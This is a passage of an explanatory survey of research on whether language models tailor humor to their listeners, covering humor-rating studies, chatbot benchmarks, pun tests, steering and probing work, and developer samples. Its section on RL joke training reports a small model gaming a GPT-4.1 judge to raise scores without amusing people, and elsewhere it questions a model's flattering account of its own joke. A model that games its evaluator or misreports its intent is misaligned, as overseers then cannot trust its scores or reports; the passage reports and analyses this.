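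Japanese *oogiri* is a comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt such as what a taxi driver might say after a spiritual awakening. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from people and three models to 200 prompts. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. The models then rated the same answers.

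| Answers | Funniness, rated by people | Funniness, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answers | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Average human answers | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Least popular human answers | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1's answers | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Popular answers to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |

People's average ratings of the best and worst human answers differed by 1.33 points, while GPT-4.1's differed by only 0.18. Correlations between individual human and model ratings of funniness were also low, ranging from 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.

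The answers in the last row were unrelated to their prompts, and people found them unfunny and hard to understand. But GPT-4.1 rated them almost as highly as real answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them an average of 3.29. In Suls's terms, an unrelated answer is incongruous but offers no resolution. The models' ratings seem to reflect the incongruity but not the missing resolution, though the models may have supplied a resolution of their own.

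Sakabe and colleagues found that people's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for "empathy", while the models' funniness ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for novelty. Empathy here means relatability, which is the word used in the translated instructions to the models. The models' own answers also fell furthest behind the best human answers on this quality. So the models gave too little weight to relatability, which this audience cares about, both when judging jokes and when writing them. These results don't show that the models lack empathy in the everyday sense, because nobody measured whether they could work out what a particular rater felt.

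Ajayi and Mitra found that Llama's judgments were closer to human taste than these, so these results may not carry over to other judges, languages or types of joke.

### Learning one judge's taste from examples

*Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) came closest to testing a model of a specific listener, although that listener was another language model. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted which of two white cards GPT-4o would judge funnier. In one hand, the black card was about what to do at a sleepover once Mom goes to bed, and one possible answer was playing the trumpet for the mayor.

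The researchers used the family edition of the game, with 11 black cards and 32 white ones. They had both models judge every pair of white cards in both orders, and kept the 244 hands on which the models consistently disagreed, so Claude would nearly always be wrong if it chose its own favorite. They set aside 97 hands as examples and tested Claude on the other 147, giving it progressively more information.

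| What Claude was told | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Choose the funnier card | 0.7% |
| Choose the card that the judge will prefer | 19.0% |
| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices in the 97 example hands | 72.8% |
| Those choices and GPT-4o's reasons for them | 82.3% |

As with the *New Yorker* personas, a label helped much less than examples did. Adding the reasons also helped, correcting 24 of Claude's predictions while making 10 correct ones wrong. Winter and Lakhany suggest that a stated reason, such as a liking for absurdity, is easier to apply to an unfamiliar hand than a list of choices is.

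However, the design leaves two shortcuts open. Every example came from a hand on which the models disagreed, so Claude could have predicted GPT-4o's choice by picking the card it would not choose itself. If it had simply reversed its choices from the first condition, it would have been right 99.3% of the time. Claude evidently did not follow this rule consistently, but even a rough version would have raised its score a lot. Including hands on which the models agreed would have removed this shortcut.

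The other shortcut is to learn which cards GPT-4o chooses most often. White cards appear 194 times in the 97 examples, an average of about six times for each of the 32 cards. Claude could have learned that GPT-4o tends to choose the trumpet, whatever the black card, and applied that to new hands. This would be knowledge about the judge, but it would be shallow and useless with a new set of cards.

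Winter and Lakhany propose repeating the experiment with several judges, which would make it a version of the swap test. Claude would see examples from judges A and B, then predict both judges' choices on the same hands. If its predictions for A matched A's choices better than B's, and its predictions for B matched B's choices better than A's, it must have learned something specific to each judge. They do not conclude that Claude represents GPT-4o's mental states, and describe their result only as behavior that resembles theory of mind.

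Even without the shortcuts, few users would supply 97 examples of what they find funny, let alone explain each one. A chatbot usually has to guess a user's taste from one or a few amused replies, such as "haha".

### Jokes for a described listener

Some systems adapt their jokes to a description of the audience. *HumorPlanSearch* (Dubey, 2025) presents one with three sets of instructions: one generic, one for Indian listeners and one for young Indian listeners. For each topic, a model proposes 12 comic strategies, combines some of them, borrows ideas that worked on earlier topics and writes jokes. The system removes jokes that are too similar, and a second model scores the rest. The system then revises strategies that score poorly.

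Across nine topics, the full system scored 15.4% higher on average than a version that neither borrowed earlier ideas nor revised its strategies. The score combines a model's ratings of each joke, ratings by simulated critics such as "Enthusiastic Fan", results against other jokes, and a measure of relevance to the topic. The same kind of judge also suggested the revisions, so they may have raised scores from that judge without making the jokes funnier. The thirteen people in an early trial mainly contributed the criticism that the generic jokes were "dry", which led Dubey to add the cultural versions.

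Dubey did not report whether Indian listeners preferred the Indian jokes. One of these jokes, about developers fighting over pizza in the office kitchen, would work in most offices without the words "Arre" and "yaar". The system already writes jokes for different audiences, so Dubey could run a group version of the swap test by having Indian and non-Indian listeners rate the jokes written for each group.

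In *HumorPlanSearch*, the program receives a description of the audience in advance. A chatbot normally has to discover a user's taste during the conversation, and Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this ability in *LikeBench*. They wrote 50 detailed profiles, including each person's sense of humor, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play those people. Each simulated user talked for ten sessions of five turns with a chatbot that never saw the profile. After every turn, the simulated user rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, including "humor fit", or whether any humor suited the user's taste and the situation.

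| Model | Humor fit | Callback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.79 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.46 | 3.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.32 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.64 | 3.19 |

"Callback" measures how naturally a chatbot brings up personal details from earlier, whether or not it is joking. The reply about the spice rack would count toward both scores. Humor fit had the lowest average score of the seven qualities across the five models, by a small margin.

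Remembering facts about a user did not guarantee suitable humor. At the end, Qwen3 could list 43 facts per user, 93% of them correct. DeepSeek R1 listed only 17, 86% of them correct, but scored much higher on humor fit. GPT-5 lost points because, as its tone grew warmer, it started joking with users who disliked humor according to their profiles. Rahman and colleagues partly defend this because a real person might warm up too, while the simulated users could not change. But a system that keeps joking with someone who dislikes jokes is not adapting to that listener very well.

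If the chatbots were learning about each user, their ratings should have risen over time. Combined ratings for all seven qualities rose during the first three sessions and then fell, and GPT-5's showed almost no overall trend. Later sessions were harder by design, so the fall does not prove that the chatbots had stopped learning. In a further experiment, the chatbots kept a running summary of each user's preferences, including taste in humor. GPT-5's overall rating rose by 2.95% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.25%, but the other models did not improve.

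*LikeBench* comes closer to testing situational humor than the caption and card studies do, but its users are simulated by a language model. The researchers checked the ratings by reading conversations for only five of the profiles. They also did not have one simulated user rate jokes meant for another, so a high score for humor fit could come from mild jokes that would suit almost anybody. That comparison would be easy to add because simulated users can rate more jokes without fatigue.

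### Training a model to amuse another model

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, describes what happened when a small model, Qwen3-8B, practiced writing jokes for GPT-4.1. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a system produces many outputs and training makes the ones that earn high scores more likely. In the version used here, the program compares each joke's score *r* with the scores of other jokes from the same batch:

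advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation.

If four jokes score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes jokes like the one that scored 8 more likely and jokes like the one that scored 4 less likely, whether or not a person would laugh at them.

At first GPT-4.1 rated each joke's funniness from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon converged on repeating classic jokes. The experimenter then added points for originality. Qwen switched to absurd stories and began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a bonus about a tiny alien spaceship scored 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality.

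The experimenter next asked for a single rating of funniness that took originality into account. The scores rose again, and the highest-scoring jokes were about people being scammed by the devil. After the experimenter restarted training from an earlier point, the highest-scoring entry was a rambling story involving a cat, a laser pointer, a Realm of Snacks and mice that form a union. GPT-4.1's scores had improved steadily, but the experimenter did not find the results funny.

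A reader asked Claude 3.7 about the winning joke, and Claude rated it 6 out of 10. When the reader explained that some of the jokes were bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude lowered the rating to 3 and accurately criticized the story as disjointed. When another person tried something similar, Claude made the same criticism but still gave the joke a 7. The experiment was informal and had no systematic human ratings, but it suggests that a system can easily raise a model judge's score without amusing people.

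In one sense, Qwen had adapted to its audience extremely well. If GPT-4.1 were listener A in a swap test and a person were listener B, Qwen's jokes for GPT-4.1 would probably help produce a high D. But Qwen had received only scores, with no information about what GPT-4.1 knew or believed. It had found the judge's weaknesses by trial and error, without needing to reason about them. Training on a preference model's scores could make a chatbot popular with users in the same way.

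## Altered jokes and measurements inside the model

A finished joke shows little about how a model produced or understood it. Researchers can learn more by changing a joke slightly and seeing whether the model's response changes. They can also measure or alter the model's internal activity while it writes.

### Puns with the wrong word

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) spoiled 200 puns by replacing the double-meaning word in four ways, then asked models whether the results were still puns. One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on".

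| Replacement | New ending |
|---|---|
| A synonym of the pun word | "... a tendency to wyvern" |
| A synonym of the hidden phrase | "... a tendency to prolong" |
| Nonsense that sounds similar | "... a tendency to brag gone" |
| A random word | "... a tendency to tick" |

The seven models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral's 24B model, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from R1. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the similar-sounding replacements and 59% of the synonyms for the hidden phrase, with its scores for the other two kinds in between. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was above 83% on existing collections of puns and fell by about 50% on the new test.

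The models correctly rejected about 80% or more of ordinary sentences, but they made mistakes when a sentence looked like a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo also built a set of 1,200 sentences, half of them puns, from six common pun formulas such as "Old ... never die, they just ...". "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" removes the pun. DeepSeek-R1 recognized 98.3% of the puns, but only 69.5% of the sentences it labeled as puns were puns, which implies that it mislabeled roughly four in ten of the non-puns. In the older test set, 171 of the 173 sentences that used these formulas were puns, so a model could do well on them by recognizing the formula alone.

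Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, the model relied on a meaning that the rest of the sentence did not support. In 50, it paired words that were not similar enough in sound or spelling to make a pun.

Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may be repairing the spoiled puns, for example by reading "brag gone" as "drag on". People do this when they mishear a joke, so the similar-sounding replacements may be a slightly unfair test. The models may also have seen many of the original puns in training and recognized them despite the missing word. Either way, a model that accepts "tick" is a poor judge of whether a listener could find a second meaning. GPT-4.1 seemed to have a similar weakness in the Japanese *oogiri* study, where it rated answers to the wrong prompt almost as highly as real ones.

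These results weaken step 3 for puns, because a model can apparently recognize the form of a pun without checking how a reader would interpret it. But all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The tests also measured how well models recognize bad puns, which is a different task from writing good ones.

### Explaining simple and topical jokes

Models explain some jokes much better than others. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) asked eight models to explain 600 jokes, with 150 of each of four types: traditional puns on two meanings of one word, traditional puns on words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that required knowledge of particular people or events, and popular Reddit jokes that did not. One researcher rated each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted it as good if it scored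 at least 4 on both.

The models explained single-word puns best and topical jokes worst. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a good explanation were about 3.2 times as high for single-word puns. The odds for topical jokes were only about 6% lower than for other Reddit jokes. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from whatever separates popular Reddit jokes from traditional puns, and the need for topical knowledge seems to add little. Model size mattered more, as the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger models as for the smaller ones.

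In one topical joke, the makers of Tide detergent can afford a Super Bowl advertisement thanks to a new market in teenage snacks. The joke refers to a 2018 fad in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all identified the fad, while their smaller versions missed it. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters.

A model must know about the fad to judge whether a listener does, but that knowledge is not enough to tell the joke well. Explaining a joke to a researcher does not test whether the model can judge who else would understand it. These models, too, are from 2024 and early 2025.

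### Puns in a joking context

*Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a project for Neural Mechanics, David Bau's course on the internal workings of neural networks, changed the sentences around a pun but not the pun itself. It used 205 sentences ending in a blank that either a literal word or a pun could fill. For "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent ...", every model tested filled the blank with the literal "lawyer" rather than the pun "suit".

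The main experiment used 50 sentences for which models nearly always chose the literal word. The researchers put two completed sentences before each one, ending them either literally or with puns, such as "The dieter went to the paint store to get thinner." *Pun Awareness Across Model Sizes* gives the results for five Llama models.

| Model | Puns after literal sentences | Puns after punning sentences |
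|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 64% |

For the two smallest models, the increase of two percentage points comes from one sentence out of 50. The project calls these models "pun-blind", yet without any preceding sentences they chose the pun 16% and 25% of the time across all 205 jokes. A model can produce some of those puns without recognizing a joke. Every model completed "The arctic navigator was great at parties because he knew how to break the ..." with "ice", but "break the ice" is common enough that a model could produce it without connecting it to the Arctic.

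The larger models are clearly sensitive to a joking context. This does not show that they model a listener, because the prompts mention no listener and training on text prediction rewards continuing a pattern, such as following two puns with a third. A chatbot with the same sensitivity would joke more with a user who jokes, which could easily be mistaken for adapting to her taste. Researchers could distinguish pattern continuation from listener modeling by keeping the puns in the prompt and adding that the reader hates them.

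The project had not yet looked inside the models. Its planned next step was to find the internal features that produce the effect and switch them off. If a model then also had trouble with ordinary words with two meanings, its ability to make puns would probably depend on a more general ability to handle ambiguity.

### A direction for humor

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as humor. They prompt the model to answer questions humorously and then seriously, average the activations for each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other:

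*v* = average for humorous answers − average for serious answers.

They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* while it writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for humorous answers and (1, 2) for serious ones. Then *v* would be (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would change activations of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). Real models have thousands of activations per layer.

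Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used this method mainly to study evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models, and included humor among four additional traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended it to 53 traits. They found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored at least 70 out of 100 for humor without steering, but that steering it toward humor at the strongest setting lowered that score by an average of 27.4 points.

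The high starting score may partly reflect the questions, one of which was "Tell me a joke." A model that follows instructions will score well on that question without being humorous by default. The fall is harder to interpret, because the direction may have captured something other than humor, or strong steering may have disrupted the model's writing in general. Zeng and colleagues did not test random directions of the same size, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. They also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that steering is often unreliable and sometimes counterproductive, so the problem may not be specific to humor.

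Even a humor direction that worked perfectly would provide little evidence about audience modeling. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering is better at changing how a model speaks than what it knows. For example, adding a direction for Marie Curie does not give the model the facts of her life. Similarly, steering a chatbot toward humor might make it joke more often, but the chatbot would not learn from this whether the user remembers mentioning her spice rack.

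### Information that a model stores but does not use

To learn whether a joke depends on a representation of the listener, researchers would have to find information about the listener inside the language model and show that the model uses it. A study of rhyming couplets illustrates why they need to do both. A couplet is a little like a joke because its ending has to fit what came earlier.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and had them write the second. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model from each of three families, the probes could often predict this word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

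The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They ran the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", copied the activations at the line break into the original run, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They also tested copying the activations at the rhyme word. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the activations from every layer.

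| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the Gemma model used the information at the line break. The others kept using the first line's rhyme word instead, even though a probe could read the copy at the line break. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of prompts, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. They conclude that a successful probe is not, by itself, evidence that a model is planning.

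The same could happen with the joke "What's due this time?" The activations might contain the information that this user tidies to avoid her taxes, while the joke comes directly from the words in her earlier message.

### What models represent about their users

Researchers have inferred users' characteristics from language models' activations for several years. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on artificial conversations to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 model. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained similar probes on users' self-introductions. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used existing collections of conversations and found that probes generally did better than simple guessing in some of the later layers.

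A probe can succeed because of what a user wrote rather than anything the model worked out. If a user mentions her dissertation, a word counter could guess that she went to college. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

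share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the ceiling is 0.8, a probe that scores 0.6 recovers 33% of the range between floor and ceiling (0.1 / 0.3) when the floor is 0.5, but 71% (0.5 / 0.7) when the floor is 0.1. Garg compared four influential probing studies, one of them about user demographics, with a floor based on the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. If a probe for a user's characteristics does no better than the text alone, it is weak evidence that the model represents its users, although the model might still do so.

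Changing a representation and observing what happens provides stronger evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three small open models believed about their users, whether or not the beliefs were true. The method has four steps:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 characteristics such as education, income and emotional state.
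2. The researchers compress the model's activations from the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They insert these numbers into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, and adjust the compression until the copy gives the same answers.
4. They edit the numbers to change a belief, such as the user's income, and see whether the model's answers change.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this editing changed 78% of the answers about the targeted characteristic, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed 37% of the answers about other characteristics, so it was not very precise. The edits affected open-ended replies too. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led to cheaper travel recommendations.

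Holmov and colleagues calculate that only about 20% of what the models represented about a user was specific to that individual. The rest described a default user, who was male, European and middle-income. This looks like a large generic audience model with a smaller listener-specific part. But the proportions depend on which 13 characteristics the researchers chose, and none of them was a taste in jokes or knowledge of a particular fact.

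Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users worked poorly on natural conversations. For Llama, the probes' score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. A humor probe trained on statements such as "I love puns" might therefore fail to detect the same preference in a user who laughs at them.

### The missing experiment

These studies suggest that models represent some things about their users and can act on that information. Researchers do not yet appear to have tested whether a model uses such a representation when it jokes. They could test this by finding the part of the activations that represents the listener, removing it, and checking whether jokes tailored to the listener get worse by more than stock jokes do.

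The researchers would first have to find the right representation. They could write many conversations in which a user mentions something like the spice rack, then have someone else take over the keyboard in half of them. The model would have read about the spice rack in every conversation, but the current listener would know about it in only half. A probe for the listener's knowledge would have to do better than Garg's floor, because otherwise it might only be detecting phrases such as "this is her brother".

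If *u* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers could remove it from the activations with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

For instance, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model would then write both kinds of jokes with and without the removal, and people who knew the background would rate them blind. The ratings below are invented.

| Average rating | Intact model | Listener direction removed | Random direction removed |
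|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored jokes | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Stock jokes | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Removing the listener direction lowers the tailored jokes' scores by 2.0 points and the stock jokes' scores by 0.3, a difference of 1.7. Removing a random direction produces a difference of only 0.1. This control is needed because tailored jokes may be more fragile, in which case almost any damage to the model would lower their scores more.

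The researchers would also need to check that, after the removal, the model can still say that the first user organized the spice rack but no longer tracks whether the current listener knows this. Such a selective removal might be difficult. Sahin and colleagues found that one model handles false beliefs and outdated photographs with largely the same components, so a representation of what the listener knows may not be separate from other kinds of record-keeping.

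If removing the direction had no effect, the model might not use a representation of the listener, or it might reconstruct one from the conversation, much as the Qwen and Llama models went back to the rhyme word. Removing the direction at every layer and every position in the text would make reconstruction harder.

Researchers could also swap one listener's representation for another's instead of removing it. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method for deriving a direction for each user from past interactions and adding it to the model's activations. One of its questions is whether a user prefers responses steered with her own direction to those steered with someone else's. Making the same comparison with jokes would be a version of the swap test inside the model.

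The removal experiment could also test step 4. The researchers would remove the same direction while the same model wrote persuasive messages to the same listeners, some tailored and some generic. If the tailored jokes and the tailored messages both got worse, the model would be using the same information about the listener for both tasks. If only the jokes got worse, being funny and being persuasive would depend on different things, at least in that model.

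## Unprompted humor in real conversations with models

In nearly all the experiments so far, somebody asked a model to write or judge a joke. The four-step argument relies more on jokes that a chatbot makes unprompted in ordinary conversation. Researchers have measured these the least, and much of the evidence is examples that people chose to share.

### What counts

A reply has to meet three conditions to count as unprompted situational humor:

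1. Nobody asked for humor, either in the conversation or in the system prompt, the instructions that a business or developer gives a model before the user's first message.
2. The joke depends on something in this conversation and stops being funny without it.
3. The joke would not work in other conversations.

A joke can depend on what a user said and still work in many other conversations. If a user complains about a long meeting, a chatbot might reply that it should have been an email, which would suit anyone with the same complaint. The reply "What's due this time?" is more specific, because it would suit only someone who had admitted to tidying up to avoid a deadline. Researchers could measure how specific a joke is by pasting it into 100 other conversations on the same topic and asking people whether it still works.

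A reply can meet the conditions without being funny, so researchers also need to know how the user reacted. Meeting the conditions also does not prove that the model represented the user's mind.

### Noticing when someone would laugh

To joke at the right time, a speaker has to recognize when a laugh is likely. Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do We Laugh?*, tested a related ability using 900 text chats between pairs of Japanese speakers. Five annotators read each chat and judged, message by message, whether the next person would laugh. In one chat, a speaker admires the other's attentive husband, adds that her own doesn't seem to listen to her, and concludes, "Huh, that's strange." Most annotators thought this would get a laugh. Across all the chats, a majority predicted laughter after 3,739 of 25,289 messages, or 14.8%.

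GPT-4o then made the same judgments. It found 44.7% of the laughable moments (its recall), and 41.7% of the moments it picked were laughable (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.431.

Inoue and colleagues compare GPT-4o's F1 score with a chance level of 0.148. A program that called every message laughable would score 0.26, which is above chance but still well below GPT-4o.

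With a score of 0.431, GPT-4o predicted the majority's verdict about as well as a typical annotator did. The annotators often disagreed, and all five called a message laughable only 163 times. Together they cast 40,602 votes for "laughable", of which 12,388 were for messages that the majority also found laughable. A typical annotator therefore had a precision of 30.5%, a recall of 66.3% and an F1 of 0.42, even though each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

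The researchers also had GPT-4o explain why each laughable moment was funny and sort the explanations into ten overlapping categories. The table shows the three most common categories and the two least common.

| Reason for laughing | Laughable moments | Share GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|
| Defying expectations | 323 | 70% |
| Self-deprecating humor | 404 | 63% |
| Shared culture or understanding | 176 | 58% |
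| Nostalgia and fondness | 204 | 30% |
| Positive energy | 338 | 15% |

GPT-4o did best when a speaker defied expectations, the kind of humor that incongruity theory describes. But GPT-4o helped create the categories and assigned the moments to them, so it may just have done well on moments it could easily explain. In a much broader category, "humor and surprise", it found only 49% of the moments.

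These results only cover recognition, because GPT-4o read a conversation between two other people and never had to say anything funny. The annotators also had to guess whether the people in the chats laughed, so nobody knows whether they actually did.

### Recording the listener's reaction

Collections of jokes usually label a text as funny or not funny, which leaves out the listener. Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026), in *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, propose recording five things instead:

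- the conversation or other context, *C*
- the speaker's attempt at humor, *X*
- the listener's reaction, *Y*, which is 1 for amused and 0 for not amused
- the listener's explanation of that reaction, *R*
- the speaker's attempt to recover if the joke fails, *Z*

How a chatbot responds when a user misses its joke could be especially informative about audience modeling. Suppose the user answers "What's due this time?" with "What do you mean?" A chatbot that had kept track of what she remembered might mention the spice rack. One that had not might reasonably but wrongly assume the joke was about library books and explain that they have due dates.

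So far, the researchers have worked mainly on the explanations. They took material from TED talks and sitcoms and had GPT-4o mini explain why the audience laughed. With their first prompt, 17 of 31 explanations were acceptable. Many of the failures came from jokes that depended on a picture or on earlier remarks missing from the transcript, and the model often invented an explanation anyway. The researchers revised the prompt to have the model check whether the text was sufficient, which raised the number to 27. They then generated 307 explanations.

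None of this material comes from conversations with chatbots, and TED speakers prepare their jokes for a crowd. Researchers could still use the format for chatbot conversations if they added the system prompt and noted whether anyone had asked for humor. They would also need to include replies without jokes to measure how often a model makes jokes.

### Systems built to joke

Before chatbots could joke fluently, some developers built separate programs to supply the humor. Joe Toplyn, a former television comedy writer, introduced Witscript in 2021 to improvise jokes in conversation. The original version picked out keywords from a sentence, linked them through wordplay to make a punchline, and used a language model to fill in the words leading up to it. Later versions added jokes that did not rely on wordplay. Witscript's jokes responded to what someone had just said, but they were not unprompted,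 because the program was built only to joke. It also worked from the latest sentence, so it could not use remarks from earlier in the conversation.

A more recent system performs stand-up comedy about being a machine. For *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues interviewed five people with comedy experience and analyzed 50 stand-up videos. They found that comedians often build jokes on their own identity, and designed an AI performer to do the same. It introduced itself as "standup.exe" and described its version of sleep as "defrag and reboot".

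Thirty-two people watched this performer and a baseline version, in random order. On average, they rated the machine-identity version 4.89 for humor and the baseline 3.72, a statistically significant difference. Several people praised it for not pretending to be human. They were less amused when it kept talking about how badly humans treated it, which one participant called "just complaining".

The study does not show that the machine identity made the difference. The baseline prompt specified only a talk show with jokes and entertainment, while the machine-identity prompt also specified comic techniques, a three-part joke structure and pauses for laughter. A fairer baseline would have included the same instructions with a different identity or no identity.

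Jokes about being a machine are also easy to reuse. A chatbot that jokes about never having slept is using a fact about itself that is true in every conversation. Such a joke may be unprompted and well received, but it requires only a generic audience model.

### What developers ask for

Developers want their chatbots to be somewhat funny. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) lists "witty conversationalists" among the people whose character the company admires. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will have "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth". The document allows Claude to be more playful in casual conversations and more precise in technical ones.

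OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" and adds that the assistant shouldn't take itself too seriously, since "it's a matrix of numbers, after all!" In one example of a mistake, a user says she feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is, and the assistant jokes that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down. OpenAI objects that the assistant is pretending to have feelings. The joke would also be a poor choice for a user who had just said she was sad.

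These documents make it less surprising that a chatbot jokes unprompted, because its developer wanted it to. Joking at all is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about its listener, and the evidence has to come from which joke it makes and to whom. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its specification. A model could follow the guidance on humor fairly well just by knowing generalities, such as that grieving people rarely want jokes.

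### Samples from Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed examples from a developer are in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Because Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public, it included a section of staff impressions and favorite outputs. It calls these illustrative and warns that they may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

| Sample | Did anyone ask for humor? | Where else would it work? |
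|---|---|---|
| "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." | Anthropic does not give the prompt | Almost anywhere |
| A remark that people invented "workaholic" but not "restoholic" | The bot's instructions invited it | Any conversation about overwork |
| A comment on inheriting notes about a "lawyer joke" and a pennant | The bot's instructions invited it | Only among people who know the history |
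| A reply that stops in the middle of a sentence | Apparently not | Conversations with a similar complaint |
| Long comic stories in reply to the repeated message "hi" | Not explicitly | Any conversation with someone who keeps typing "hi" |

Anthropic presents the cartographer joke as evidence that the model can invent puns, whereas earlier Claude Opus models mostly recycled puns from the internet. That would make it less likely that the model memorized its puns. But the puns tend to be about the model's favorite technical and philosophical subjects, and nothing in them depends on the listener.

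The "restoholic" remark and the comment on the notes come from a bot in Anthropic's main social channel on Slack. It was instructed to reply when someone addressed it or when it had something thoughtful or funny to contribute. The bot posted the comment on the notes after it was upgraded to a new model version, and compared the experience to waking up with somebody else's diary. Of the samples, this comment is the closest to a callback, since colleagues who remembered the lawyer joke would get more out of it than a newcomer. But the bot had notes on what had happened in the channel, so it did not need to work out what its colleagues knew.

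In another exchange, a colleague asked which training run the bot would undo. It answered, "whichever one taught me to say 'i don't have preferences'". Anthropic reports that the bot had rated this comment 8 out of 10 when deciding whether to post it, calling it a "recursive RLHF joke" (RLHF is a form of training on human preferences). Its stated reason was about the structure of the joke rather than who would read it.

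The strongest example of situational humor is a reply that ends mid-sentence. A user had pointed out that the model tended to wrap up conversations too early. The model wrote about how hard it was not to end its reply, then stopped after the words "it's just". The joke depends on the user's complaint and on her expecting a complete sentence.

The user didn't get the joke at first and asked whether the reply had been cut off or was intentional. The model said it was intentional, but this is weak evidence of intent because the question had offered it that flattering explanation. Researchers could test the model's account by cutting off ordinary replies at random and asking the same question. If the model also said those interruptions were jokes, researchers should give very little weight to its account of this one.

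When a user typed nothing but "hi" over and over, the model invented elaborate stories, including one in which the animals of "Hi-topia" confront the villain "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The blogger Coagulopath (2026) argues that these stories were not spontaneous, because people type "hi" hundreds of times only to test a chatbot, and a model can infer that the tester is looking for creativity.

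Recognizing a test would be a small piece of audience modeling, but it would apply equally to everyone who ran the test. The stories differed between conversations even though the users had all sent the same word, so the differences came from randomness in how models generate text, not from anything the model had learned about the users.

Anthropic also had the model read staff discussions about it and then describe its own behavior. According to the resulting summary, users found it funnier than earlier models, but it tended to assume that readers shared its knowledge. One copy of the model concluded that it had "a thinner model of yours", meaning the reader's mind, than its predecessors had. If both observations are right, a model can become funnier while getting worse at tracking what its listener knows, which would count against step 2. But these are only impressions, and Anthropic cautions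 that the model's accounts of itself are overly neat. The complaints about its assumptions also seem to come largely from technical work, where it may write differently than when it jokes.

### Why shared examples mislead

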